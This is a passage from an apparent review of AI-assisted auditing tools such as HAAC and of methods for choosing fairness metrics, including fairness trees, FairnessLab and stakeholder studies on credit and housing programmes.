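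A rough version of this test would need no new participants. The students chose failure types for their 248 unassisted probes without seeing the Detector's answers, so running the Detector on those conversations would show how often its answers match theirs. A match rate near 90% would suggest that the Detector and the students identify the same problems, while 50% would suggest that much of the agreement in the assisted probes came from students deferring to the Detector.

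Deferring to an AI does no harm when the AI is right, so *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) looks separately at cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked people to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences and concentrated on 280 that their fact-checking model was unsure about. People who saw only the search results and quotations the model gathered did better than unaided people when its verdict was correct (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

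HAAC's Detector presents a verdict with an explanation and a risk level, which is close to the version that misled people. Experience may not keep people from being misled. When Jain and colleagues repeated the study with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate overall.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up covering several kinds of task, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions that were hard for it. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right but did not rise significantly where they were wrong. People accepted good advice but got little better at catching bad advice, which an auditor needs to do when a Detector flags nine answers in ten.

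HAAC could still help Leila while reducing some of her deference to it. It could show her the sentence in question beside the charger's specifications and leave the verdict to her, or ask for her verdict before giving its own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's labels only after choosing their own, and the model still caught examples that people had overlooked. Either change would slow the audit a little and leave a record of what Leila thought before the AI gave its opinion.

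Suggested probes also affect how auditors think. In the HAAC study, 33 students sent only generated probes, 21 sent only their own and 17 mixed the two. Two dozen said that the Scenario Generator had given them ideas they wouldn't have had, but six described getting stuck on its style, and one wondered whether early examples "might have constrained my thought process". The effect probably depends on how people use the suggestions. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners treated them as a starting point for their own ideas. Those who edited more tended to find more failures, though the study was too small to show that the editing was the reason.

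The Detector and the Report Generator are the riskier agents, even though all three are labelled "augmented", because a wrong verdict goes into a report that somebody may act on, while a poor suggestion for a probe wastes a minute or two. Park and colleagues make a similar distinction between giving people material to reason with and doing part of the reasoning for them.

### What practitioners needed before acting

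After the student study, Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, all working at or with the same e-commerce platform. In sessions of about an hour, each tried an audit, looked at some of the students' records and listed questions they would want answered, then saw the dashboard. The sample is too small and narrow to represent the profession, but the practitioners' questions were specific.

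The practitioners first wanted to know what the auditors had covered, how often the assistant had failed and where. The dashboard showed much of this, though one practitioner had to open too many rows to find the success rates. Another asked who the auditors were and what the broad heading "safety" included. Their priorities then differed. One started with the largest group of failures and asked whether the model was at fault or the product lacked a filter. A second put privacy, fairness and policy violations first, however rare they were, and a third sorted by severity. Sorting by severity would depend on the ratings that rose sharply when the agents were on. Those ratings are a poor guide to what to fix first when 43% of entries are high or critical, most of them for probes that didn't succeed.

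They also wanted to reproduce failures. Their teams test a product, fix it, and test it again to compare the results, so a finding is most useful if someone can replay it after the fix. One clean replay isn't enough to show that the fix worked. If an unfixed assistant gives Leila's bad answer 15% of the time, it takes 19 replays before its chance of passing them all falls below 5%. Longer conversations are harder to replay, since Leila's second message may not make sense if the assistant answers her first one differently. The team added longer conversations only after the student study, so the success rates are weak evidence about them.

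Third, the four practitioners wanted evidence about the auditing agents. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." They asked when the team had last updated the Scenario Generator's methods, why the generator chose particular probes and whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive. They worried that a model auditing another model would share its blind spots, and some expected companies to replace human auditors with such agents to save money.

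HAAC already stores the conversation, the Detector's verdict and the auditor's verdict. Park and colleagues recommend that such records also identify which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor changed and which version of each agent was used. Without the version information, a practitioner who sees failures fall from 20 to 10 after an update can't tell whether the assistant improved or the Detector changed.

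## Fairness trees, toolkits and trade-off charts: guiding the choice of metric

People choosing a fairness metric often worry about different mistakes, as the practitioners who tried HAAC did. A fairness tree is a flowchart meant to help them choose. Users answer questions about the decision and its effects, and each answer rules out some metrics until one remains.

The best-known fairness tree comes with Aequitas, a free audit toolkit that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2018. The user uploads past decisions and true outcomes, chooses which groups to compare, and gets a report with many metrics for each group. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) report that both the data scientists and the policymakers who tried it before release complained that they couldn't navigate so many metrics and that nothing linked the metrics to their own problem. The team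 then designed the tree with policymakers.

### One housing programme, from the first question to the metric

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania pays overdue rent for some tenants facing eviction, on a first-come, first-served basis. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, built a model that picks the 100 tenants most likely to need homelessness services within a year, because the county can help about 100 people a month. Two members of the team had helped to create the Aequitas tree, and the team chose the metric to which the tree leads. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) explains each branch, and the county's path through them would look like this:

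1. The county decides whether to compare how many people the model selects from each group or how often it makes mistakes about them. Comparing selections would lead to demographic parity, or to equal numbers from each group. But need is unequal: Black residents made up 60% of those who became homeless and 14% of the county's population. The county chooses mistakes.
2. It decides whether to trust its records of who became homeless. These miss people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas and never use a shelter. Vajiac and colleagues accepted the records because most homeless people in the county use such services at some point, particularly in winter. A "no" would have led to counterfactual fairness.
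3. It decides whether the intervention is assistive or punitive, meaning whether selection helps or hurts. Rent money helps, so the harmful mistake is a false negative, which here means missing someone who will become homeless. A false positive, selecting someone who would have kept their home, wastes money but doesn't hurt that person.
4. It decides whether it can reach most people in need or only a small fraction. "A small fraction" leads to recall parity, another name for equal opportunity. Among people who would become homeless, the model should select the same share in each group.

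For the fourth answer, the team treated the money as scarce, though this is not obvious. In each monthly pool of tenants, about 75 people become homeless within a year, which is fewer than the 100 places. The county could help them all if it knew who they were, but only about 20 of the 100 tenants the model selects are among them.

If the county answered "most people" instead, it would have to choose whose chances to compare, and each choice leads to a different metric. The figures below are invented.

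| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants facing eviction | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tenants who would become homeless | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, tenants the programme misses | 20 | 10 |
| All tenants the programme doesn't help | 900 | 950 |
| Share missed among people in need (false negative rate) | 20% | 20% |
| Share in need among people not helped (false omission rate) | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Share missed among all tenants | 2% | 1% |

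The programme is fair by the false negative rate, but on the other two measures it fails Group A about twice as often.

Changing the third answer changes the metric more, even though the model and its predictions stay the same. If a landlord used the same risk scores to turn tenants down, being selected would hurt people, so the concern would be false positives. Someone who cared most about tenants who would never have become homeless would arrive at false positive rate parity, meaning that the landlord wrongly rejects the same share of these tenants in each group.

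### What the tree leaves open

The tree gives the county a metric, but doesn't specify a target or which groups to compare. Vajiac and colleagues wanted their model to find a higher share of the Black people in need than of the white people in need, to reduce an existing disparity. Their two best models did so, with ratios of 1.34 and 1.14. Aequitas lets the user set the acceptable range. With the common 80% threshold, that range is 0.8 to 1.25, so Aequitas would flag the 1.34 as unfair. It would pass the ratios for women compared with men, 0.9 and 0.87, which the team described as slightly under-serving women.

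The largest gap in the study was between people who had been homeless before and people who became homeless for the first time. One of the best models found 55% of the people who had been homeless before and would be again, but only 4% of the first-timers, who make up about half of the people in need. A county that followed the tree perfectly and compared only protected features, such as race and gender, would miss this gap.

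The tree's creators have also chosen different metrics for what appears to be the same case. Saleiro and colleagues chose the false omission rate when they audited a model that an unnamed large city planned to use to offer social services to 150 people at high risk of returning to the criminal justice system. In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) described a Los Angeles programme with the same number of places and the same accuracy, but they rejected the false omission rate and chose equal opportunity.

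The Los Angeles figures show why the later choice is better. Of 415,614 people with repeated past cases, 18,374 (4.42%) had a new case or jail booking within six months. The model selected 150 people, including 109 of these. Among the people it did not select, the rate was 4.40%. So with a programme this small, a group's false omission rate is almost exactly the rate at which its members have a new case or booking, whomever the model selects. The earlier audit found a false omission rate 1.6 times as high for African Americans as for white people, but this gap mostly reflected the difference in how often members of the two groups had new cases or bookings.

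The false negative rate would have been no more useful. The model found 0.81% of people in need in the best-served group and 0.66% of white people in need. The second figure is about a fifth lower, but the corresponding false negative rates, 99.19% and 99.34%, are nearly identical.

Hispanic people were under-represented among the 150. Rodolfa and colleagues calculated that the city could equalise the shares by using a slightly different cut-off score for each group. This would lower the proportion of correct choices from 72.7% to 70.7%, a difference of three people. Alternatively, the city could keep the original 150 and add 68 places. The researchers also offered a version that gave more help to groups with higher rates of return, and left the decision to the city.

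### Whose answers go into the tree

Lingwei Cheng at Carnegie Mellon University wrote an interactive pilot version of the tree, in which users can click on a branch for explanations and examples. Users who can't decide between two answers follow each to a metric, then rank the results. This is sensible because people may find it easier to judge two concrete metrics than an abstract question.

The pilot's intended users include people whose lives the system will affect, and they may answer differently from officials. The workshop slides *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems* (Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng, 2023) use the example of a model that selects patients for diabetes screening. The tree leads an administrator who thinks wasted screenings are worse than missed patients to the false positive rate, and a patient who thinks the opposite to the false negative rate. Ghani and colleagues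 call the tree a starting point for a conversation between the two, and it at least shows them which answer they disagree about.

Whether it works that way with real patients or tenants is unknown, because none of the papers and guides on fairness trees discussed here reports a test with affected people. In *Fairness Tree Workshop*, Cheng, Ghani and Rodolfa (2023) had participants at a public policy conference play the parts of the people involved, but the choices a policy analyst makes when playing a tenant are poor evidence of what tenants would choose. The City of Amsterdam recommends inviting a representative sample of affected people to discuss what fairness means before anyone selects a metric, but it reports no trial of this either.

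In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) present another decision tree, the Fairness Compass, developed at the insurer AXA. They emphasise that the path through the tree documents the reasons for a choice. This is the best argument for trees, because a critic can point to the exact answer they would change. That is impossible when developers report only that the model satisfies demographic parity.

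But the value of a record of answers depends on the thinking behind them. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) objects that people can use the Compass properly only if they already have some idea of how to make the value judgements it requires. *FairCompass* (2023), which builds the Compass into a larger tool, warns against assuming that the tree's conclusion is always correct. In that paper, applying the tree to data on reoffending could reasonably lead to demographic parity, which a system can satisfy while treating individuals very unfairly.

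The questions in a fairness tree limit which metrics a user can reach. No path through the Aequitas tree leads to conditional statistical parity, to consistency between similar people or to a rule about which features the model may use. Some cases also don't fit the questions. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that identified police officers at risk of harmful encounters with the public, so that the department could offer them training or counselling. Such an intervention may help an officer or damage their career, and the team looked at both kinds of error.

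*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls its chart a "decision diagram" rather than a tree because each branch of an ordinary decision tree ends by dictating one metric. The City of Amsterdam allows several definitions for different purposes, as long as the analyst keeps the results separate. This seems wiser than prescribing one metric, since people asked about fairness often want more than one. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) instead adds more questions, using twelve criteria that include whether the model is generative. A longer chart can cover more cases, but it also has more questions that users may answer by guessing.

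Users who choose a suitable metric can still be misled by its name. City of Amsterdam gives the right formula for demographic parity but labels it "Positive Predictive Value", the usual name for the quantity compared in the outcome test. Anyone who looked up that name in a toolkit would calculate the wrong metric.

### FairnessLab: putting a value on each outcome

A tree treats all false negatives as equally bad, and all false positives too. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, present a web tool in which the user decides how good or bad each outcome is. The user answers six questions:

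- What is each outcome worth to the decision-maker?
- What is it worth to the decision subjects?
- Which groups should the tool compare?
- Which members of those groups have a moral claim to equal consideration?
- Does justice mean equality, or something else, such as doing the best for the worst-off group?
- How much of the decision-maker's benefit is it right to give up for fairness?

The tool then tries many combinations of cut-off scores for the groups. It plots each combination as a dot, with the decision-maker's benefit on one axis and fairness on the other. A combination is Pareto-efficient if no other combination improves one measure without worsening the other. A red line joins the Pareto-efficient dots, and the user can ignore the rest.

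Suppose the lender with 200 applicants from the start of this reference gains 1 unit from each loan that is repaid and loses 2 from each default. A borrower gains 1 from a loan they repay and loses 1 by defaulting, and a rejected applicant gets 0. The first row below shows the lender's current rule, and the other two show invented alternatives. Fairness here means a small gap between the two groups' average benefits.

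| Rule | Group A: repaid, defaulted | Group B: repaid, defaulted | Lender's benefit | Average benefit, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 48, 8 | 24, 14 | 28 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Stricter for B | 48, 8 | 22, 6 | 42 | 0.40 and 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Stricter for both | 36, 4 | 22, 6 | 38 | 0.32 and 0.16 | 0.16 |

The current rule is not Pareto-efficient, because being stricter with Group B would raise the lender's benefit and narrow the gap. Group B would also gain, since eight fewer of its members would default and only two good borrowers would miss out on loans. Choosing between the two stricter rules involves a trade-off, because being stricter with both groups narrows the gap further but reduces the lender's benefit by 4 units.

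This rule also does nothing for Group B. The gap narrows only because Group A loses 12 good loans and avoids just 4 defaults. For a user who defines justice as doing the best for the worst-off group, the rule would bring no gain in fairness and would drop off the red line.

The question about moral claims has an even larger effect, because changing its answer reverses the fairness ranking of the three rules. If only qualified applicants have a claim to equal consideration, the present rule gives both groups an average benefit of 0.80, so the gap is zero, as equal opportunity requires. Being stricter with Group B opens a gap of 0.07, and being stricter with both groups widens it to 0.13.

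Hertweck and colleagues applied FairnessLab to COMPAS, a risk score used in parts of the American criminal justice system. They found cut-offs that did better on both bias and efficiency, but warned that separate cut-offs can't make such a system fair. Setting separate cut-offs by race may also be illegal. Rodolfa and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about whether the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* would prohibit such adjustments.

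The tool has the same gap in its evidence as the trees. Hertweck and colleagues report no user study, so it is unclear whether people can give meaningful numbers for harms such as a wrongful detention. The person entering the numbers may also be the decision-maker, who would have to guess how bad a default or a night in jail is for someone else.

### Toolkits built mainly for developers

Large technology companies offer more general toolkits. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn calculate fairness metrics and include methods for reducing unfairness. With little or no programming, users of Google's What-If Tool can edit one person's details to see whether the prediction changes, or adjust cut-offs for different groups. Fairness Indicators, also from Google, compares a classifier's results across groups and cut-offs. These tools are mainly for people who build or test models. *Fairness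 in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German overview, describes Aequitas as suitable for outside auditors too, because it needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes.

Fairness Indicators comes with advice from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning project, on choosing metrics. For a camera that detects faces, TensorFlow recommends concentrating on missed faces, because a false detection is only a slight annoyance. For a filter that removes toxic comments, it recommends checking both kinds of error, since removing harmless comments silences people and missing toxic ones exposes them to abuse. It also tells users to allow for chance when a group is small, and warns that equal results on every metric can't guarantee fairness.

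Most of the well-known research on how practitioners cope with such tools is several years old. In 2019 Kenneth Holstein and colleagues reported, from interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267 more, that many teams lacked the demographic data that common metrics require. In 2022 Wesley Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to think aloud while using fairness toolkits. They wanted more help fitting the metrics to their field and explaining the results to non-technical colleagues. Agathe Balayn and colleagues, who studied 30 practitioners in 2023, raised the concern that toolkits encourage a "checkbox culture", in which harms outside the listed metrics get less attention.

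In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) still consider AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn too demanding for many practitioners. They tested whether a brief warning and a simple chart could help people who would never use a fairness toolkit.

### A warning and a bar chart

Li and Toxtli-Hernández recruited 48 people online in the United States, all with some college education. They excluded 14 for failing attention checks or not following instructions, which left 17 in each of two groups. Each participant had ten minutes to build the most accurate model they could for predicting mortgage approvals from 10,000 real records. (The paper's discussion of limitations gives the time as five minutes.) Participants ticked the features to use, chose one of three algorithms and pressed a button to train the model.

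One group saw only accuracy scores and example predictions. In the other group, anyone who ticked race, gender or ethnicity saw a warning that the field could introduce bias, but they could ignore it. After training, this second group also saw a chart of each demographic group's result on the measure used to assess equal opportunity.

| Average per participant | Without warning and chart | With warning and chart |
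|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features used, out of 3 | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Largest equal opportunity gap | 14.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Moral acceptability of own model, from 1 to 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 |

The first two differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two could be. Li and Toxtli-Hernández suggest that people who saw the chart judged their models more harshly because they could see the remaining unfairness. If that is right, an organisation shouldn't treat its staff's satisfaction with a model as a sign that the model is fair.

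The same people saw both the warning and the chart, so the study can't show which of them worked. The warning alone may explain the drop in sensitive features, since people in an experiment tend to do what they think is expected of them. Leaving out such features is also a doubtful measure of success, because a model can still discriminate through correlated features such as postcodes. Sensitive data can also help reduce unfairness, as in Los Angeles, where the city needed to know people's race to correct the under-representation of Hispanic people. The smaller equal opportunity gap is better evidence, but Li and Toxtli-Hernández don't report whether the fairer models were less accurate.

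The researchers chose equal opportunity as the fairness metric, so participants didn't have to choose one. This probably made the chart easier to use, but participants who would have preferred demographic parity couldn't check whether their model satisfied it.

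## The Fairness Explainer and Explorer: choosing a metric alone and in a group

Li and Toxtli-Hernández chose which metric their participants saw. Other researchers want people to choose for themselves, which requires learning what they prefer, and many have tried to do this without mentioning metrics. Some show participants the decisions of two or three models, ask which is fairest or most discriminatory, and infer the preferred metric from the answer. Others ask people to divide money between loan applicants, or to mark individual decisions as fair or unfair, and then calculate which metric fits the responses.

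In *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues review these methods and say that they reduce mental effort but hide the metrics, so the inferred preference may not be the real one. Suppose someone compares the lender that approved 56 people in Group A and 38 in Group B with a lender that approves the same number in each group, and prefers the first. The first lender satisfied equal opportunity, equalized odds and, with credit history as the relevant feature, conditional statistical parity. Any of these three metrics could explain the choice, or the person may simply want fewer defaults.

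### Asking people directly

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) explained the metrics to stakeholders and asked for their views. Their interface shows the predictions of a model like the one Allegheny County uses to screen calls to its child abuse hotline. One screen compares the model's results across groups, and another shows two cases side by side. A third ranks all cases by their similarity to a chosen one, and the user decides how much each feature counts.

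Eight social work students and four parents each spent about 90 minutes with a researcher. For five features, including the child's age and the family's race, they said whether a fair model should meet each of three conditions. They said yes to equalized odds 67% of the time, to statistical parity 43%, and to leaving the feature out of the model 42%. Each percentage comes from 60 answers, but people mostly gave the same answer for every feature. For equalized odds, eight people said yes for all five features and four said no for all five.

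Megha Srivastava and colleagues had earlier asked members of the public to compare models and found that statistical parity came closest to participants' idea of fairness. Asking people directly may have changed the answer, but the different subject may have too, since the earlier study was about criminal risk and skin cancer.

Direct questions were also ambiguous. Some participants took the question about statistical parity to mean whether equal rates would be enough, some whether they were necessary, and some whether developers should force the rates to be equal. One parent who thought similar rates were desirable still answered no, because a model could be fair without them. Participants also struggled to compare cases that differed in several ways, and they all agreed on which child, if either, should have priority in only one of 14 prepared pairs.

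*Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) describes FairHIL, an interface designed with loan officers and data scientists at an Italian bank. Its main display is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which features seem to influence which others. Data scientists could choose from five metrics. Loan officers got only demographic parity, the difference in approval rates between groups, because it is relatively simple. But in the design workshops, the loan officers had mostly discussed individuals, above all whether an applicant could afford the loan. Demographic parity doesn't capture this, so FairHIL also lets users combine features into their own measure.

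When 17 of the bank's staff tried FairHIL, both loan officers and data scientists asked for more information on how the metrics worked and which to select. The data scientists asked most, which suggests that even people who build models need more than a list of metrics. Both groups were more interested in the relationships between features than in the fairness scores. Four of the eight loan officers said they would use the builder to measure affordability.

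### Explain, ask, review, negotiate

Luo and colleagues tried to explain more metrics in more depth, and they added a group negotiation. Their process is called EARN, for explain, ask, review and negotiate. In an individual session, each person explores the metrics with the Fairness Explainer and Explorer. The researcher then asks them to rank their three favourite metrics and give their fairness thresholds and reasons. In a team session, people review the definitions together and negotiate a shared choice.

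The tool covers eight metrics. Six compare groups: demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalized odds, the outcome test and conditional statistical parity. Users can apply these six to one protected feature or to a combination of them. The other two, counterfactual fairness and consistency, concern individuals.

Suppose Omar, who knows nothing about AI, wants to see whether a credit-rating model treats young people fairly. He selects "Age". For each group metric, the tool shows a definition in words and three bars: one for people under 25, one for everyone else and one for the difference. For conditional statistical parity, he also has to choose whether to compare people with the same kind of job, savings, employment or credit history, and he picks job.

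If the bars don't make sense to him, he can open a view in which each applicant is a small picture. The tool sorts the pictures into coloured boxes by age, job and the model's prediction, and writes the formula underneath with the coloured boxes and their head counts in place of symbols. For skilled workers, with invented numbers, he might see:

Under 25: 12 rated good / (12 rated good + 8 rated bad) = 60%

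25 and over: 45 rated good / (45 rated good + 15 rated bad) = 75%

Difference = 15 percentage points

Clicking on a picture highlights that person's row in a table of all the applicants. On the overview screen, Omar sets his threshold with a slider. The metric's dot is green, meaning fair, at 20% and red at 10%. He can also overrule the model. If he changes the rating of one of the eight rejected young workers to good, the rate for the young rises to 65% and the difference shrinks to 10 points. Eight of the 18 people who tested the tool praised these instant updates.

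One slider sets the threshold for all six group metrics, so Omar can't set a 15-point limit for the gap in approvals and a 5-point limit for the gap among qualified people. He might well want different limits, since the six gaps measure different things.

### What 18 people chose

Luo and colleagues recruited 18 people without AI training to act as decision subjects. The model rated applicants in the German Credit Dataset, 1,000 loan cases that researchers often use to study fairness. Its ratings matched the experts' for 76% of the 200 applicants in the test set. The tool treated age, gender and foreign-worker status as protected features.

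Seven people chose conditional statistical parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness, five chose consistency, and one each chose equal opportunity and equalized odds. (These add up to 20 because two people who couldn't decide between counterfactual fairness and consistency are counted twice.) Nobody ranked demographic parity first and only two people ranked it third, although it is the most widely used metric in AI fairness research. Five people objected that demographic parity ignores whether applicants are qualified.

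Seven of the 18 participants ranked conditional statistical parity first, and 15 had it in their top three. Its supporters thought that features such as employment and savings should count, and that people should be compared with others in the same position. One participant disagreed, pointing out that age affects both credit history and employment, so the metric can hide unfairness towards an age group.

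Counterfactual fairness appealed to people who felt that age or gender should make no difference to anyone's result. The tool tests this by changing only the protected feature. One participant noticed that the model gave those features almost no weight, so changing them had little effect, although she could still see a gap between age groups. Supporters of consistency liked being able to compare themselves with similar people, but five participants doubted that anyone could define "similar" objectively.

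The score for groups and subgroups is a gap, so a lower threshold is stricter. For individuals, a higher threshold is stricter because the score measures how consistently the model treats people.

| | Groups | Subgroups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mean threshold | 9.28% | 13.00% | 92.44% |
| Lowest and highest threshold | 0% and 30% | 0% and 32% | 70% and 100% |

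The individual threshold of 92.44% is less strict than it sounds when applied to counterfactual fairness, where it would let the model change its rating of about 15 of the 200 test applicants because of their gender alone. Probably not every participant who moved the slider had this in mind.

Seven people allowed larger gaps between subgroups than between groups, ten set the same threshold for both, and one was stricter about subgroups. Some explained that comparing more features calls for more leeway. Leniency also makes statistical sense because subgroups are smaller, so their results vary more by chance.

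Luo and colleagues describe the average thresholds as stricter than the law expects, but the two can't be compared directly because the legal figure they cite, 80%, is a ratio, while the participants' thresholds were differences.

### How three teams reached agreement

The researchers formed three teams of six, placing people with similar preferences in different teams so that they would have something to negotiate. One member of the third team didn't attend. Each team had an hour and could use the tool. Everyone on the team had to approve the result. The researchers stayed out of the discussions.

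The first team worked mainly by majority vote. It chose subgroups over single groups, eliminated the three least popular metrics and narrowed the list to conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Then it split three to three. One member argued that group metrics could give a woman credit ahead of a man with the same income just to balance the totals. Another replied that he would choose individual fairness only if he were selfish. The team accepted his suggestion to use both, with conditional statistical parity as the general rule and counterfactual fairness as a second check when somebody complained.

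In the second team, each person presented and defended their top three metrics, and nobody changed their mind. The team then tried to vote on a joint list, but this also failed because they would accept only unanimous decisions. A member then proposed grouping people by conditional statistical parity and checking individual fairness within each group. For the individual fairness check, everyone but one person wanted counterfactual fairness, and the exception wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

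Two people dominated the third team's debate. One wanted to start with relevant features such as employment. The other argued that the lender should first make sure that age, gender and foreign-worker status had no effect, and only then consider employment. The second speaker won, so the team put counterfactual fairness first, followed by conditional statistical parity, with subgroups based on at least age and gender.

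### What the agreements would require of a lender

All three agreements are incomplete as fairness criteria. Luo and colleagues don't report that any team agreed on a threshold or decided which relevant feature conditional statistical parity should use. A model could pass when the lender compares people with similar jobs but fail when it compares people with similar savings, so the lender could pick whichever feature made the model look better. The lender would also need to record every applicant's age and gender, even if the model never used them.

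The order of the metrics matters because the two can conflict. Under the third team's agreement, a lender could pass the tool's counterfactual test by removing the protected features from the model. Suppose the model then approves 60% of young women in skilled jobs and 75% of older men in the same jobs, because it also uses savings. The lender could close the gap by setting an easier cut-off for young women. But some of them would then be approved only because of their age and gender, so the model would fail the counterfactual test, which the team put first. The model would satisfy both metrics if it used only the job, but it would then ignore savings, which may help predict who will repay.

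Under the first team's agreement, the lender could use the easier cut-off, since conditional statistical parity comes first. An older man who narrowly missed approval could then complain, and the counterfactual check would show that the model would have approved him if he were a young woman. If the lender upheld every such complaint, the gap would return. If the lender removed the protected features from the model, no complaint could succeed under the tool's version of the test. The complaints procedure also helps only people who suspect that something is wrong.

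The second team's agreement is the most demanding, because the model must pass all three tests. To test consistency, the lender must define similarity, which participants doubted anyone could do objectively. The tool compares each person with their five nearest neighbours. Any cut-off will separate some nearly identical people, so a perfect score is unrealistic and the missing threshold matters even more.

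### Did the teams really agree?

The study shows that people without AI training can discuss fairness metrics for an hour, give reasons and reach a result without an expert's help. This was not obvious, since even the bank's data scientists had wanted more guidance on which metrics to select. The study provides weaker evidence that the participants came to share a view.

The second team's discussion suggests that its members compromised without being persuaded. The woman who proposed the compromise had told the researchers in her individual session that dividing people by features such as credit history wasn't fair, and conditional statistical parity wasn't in her top three. A teammate who had doubted the value of counterfactual fairness also accepted the compromise. Nobody had changed their mind after hearing the others' reasons, so these two probably gave way because time was passing and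 two attempts had already failed. The third team's outcome may have depended as much on who spoke most as on the arguments. Asking everyone privately afterwards whether they still supported the agreement would have helped to show whether they had been persuaded or had just grown tired, but Luo and colleagues report no such check.

All three teams in the experiment combined metrics instead of choosing between them, but no participant had to build the model, pay for extra defaults or turn down an applicant. A lender would probably have asked how each added metric would affect its losses, and a loan officer might have asked about affordability. The participants were also young, with an average age of 28, and 17 of the 18 had a university degree. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few people, one type of stakeholder and one scenario.

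Eight participants found the tool mentally demanding, and six wanted to know what the metrics would mean in practice. One said, "I can understand how they are calculated but don't know what the point is." Following a calculation is different from understanding a metric, a distinction that researchers later tested with another tool, FairAware. The Fairness Explainer and Explorer also limited people to metrics that experts had defined, whereas later credit-rating studies let people write their own criteria.

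### WeBuildAI: voting on each decision

Luo and colleagues calculated the result of a hypothetical vote in which each first choice earned three points, each second choice two and each third choice one. Conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Voting would have been quicker, but it wouldn't have produced the idea of a second check for people who complain, or shown anyone why others disagreed.

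In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used a form of voting that doesn't require people to agree on a principle. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each built a small model of their views, either by answering dozens of questions about which of two organisations should get a donation or by writing a scoring rule. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another B, C, A, B wins with three points to A's two and C's one. A staff member sees the top 12 and makes the final decision.

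In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the combined models spread the food more evenly than the staff had and sent more of it to poorer areas, while the median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. This simulation is stronger evidence than the credit study offers, because it shows what the group's choices would do in practice. The method still depends on how much each group's vote should count, which voting doesn't settle. Lee and colleagues averaged the participants' suggestions, which gave the charity's staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The people who eat the food had no vote, although staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors she cared about most.

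Voting and negotiation start from options that somebody else has drawn up. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a critique based on the assignment of students to schools, argues that methods built on individual preferences may hold back progress towards social justice, and calls for more expressive forms of participation. For instance, a parent who is asked to rank five schools can't use the ranking to say that all five need more money.

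## Credit-rating studies in which people wrote their own fairness criteria

Two studies from 2026 let people without AI training go beyond a fixed list of fairness metrics. In one, Luo and colleagues let participants choose a separate metric for each feature of a loan application or describe their own. In the other, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), participants started with their own words and turned them into criteria that a computer could check.

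Both studies used the German Credit Dataset and drew on the Fairness Explainer and Explorer. Participants worked one at a time with a researcher, so they did not have to agree with one another.

### A different metric for each feature

Participants in the pairing study saw all 20 of the model's features, selected the ones on which it should not discriminate, and ranked them. For each feature, they then chose one of the eight metrics from the earlier tool or a "Custom Fairness" option, where they explained their idea aloud and the researcher wrote it down. They also set a threshold for each feature-metric pair.

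Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people and analysed the choices of 26, who selected about six features each. Participants most often chose gender and foreign-worker status (21 people each), followed by age (20). AI experts who use this dataset often check only those three, but 15 participants also selected the telephone feature, 12 the number of dependents and 10 the purpose of the loan.

One participant called the telephone feature "nonsense" and asked why it should matter whether someone leaves a phone number. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, the feature actually records whether the borrower had a landline in their own name, and the loans date from 1973 to 1975. At that time, a landline may have been a sign of money or a settled home. The description participants received didn't mention landlines or the 1970s,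 though they might have objected to the feature even if it had, perhaps more strongly.

The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of features and metrics.

| Metric | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Custom fairness | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Predictive equality and outcome test together | 3 |
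| Demographic parity | 0 |

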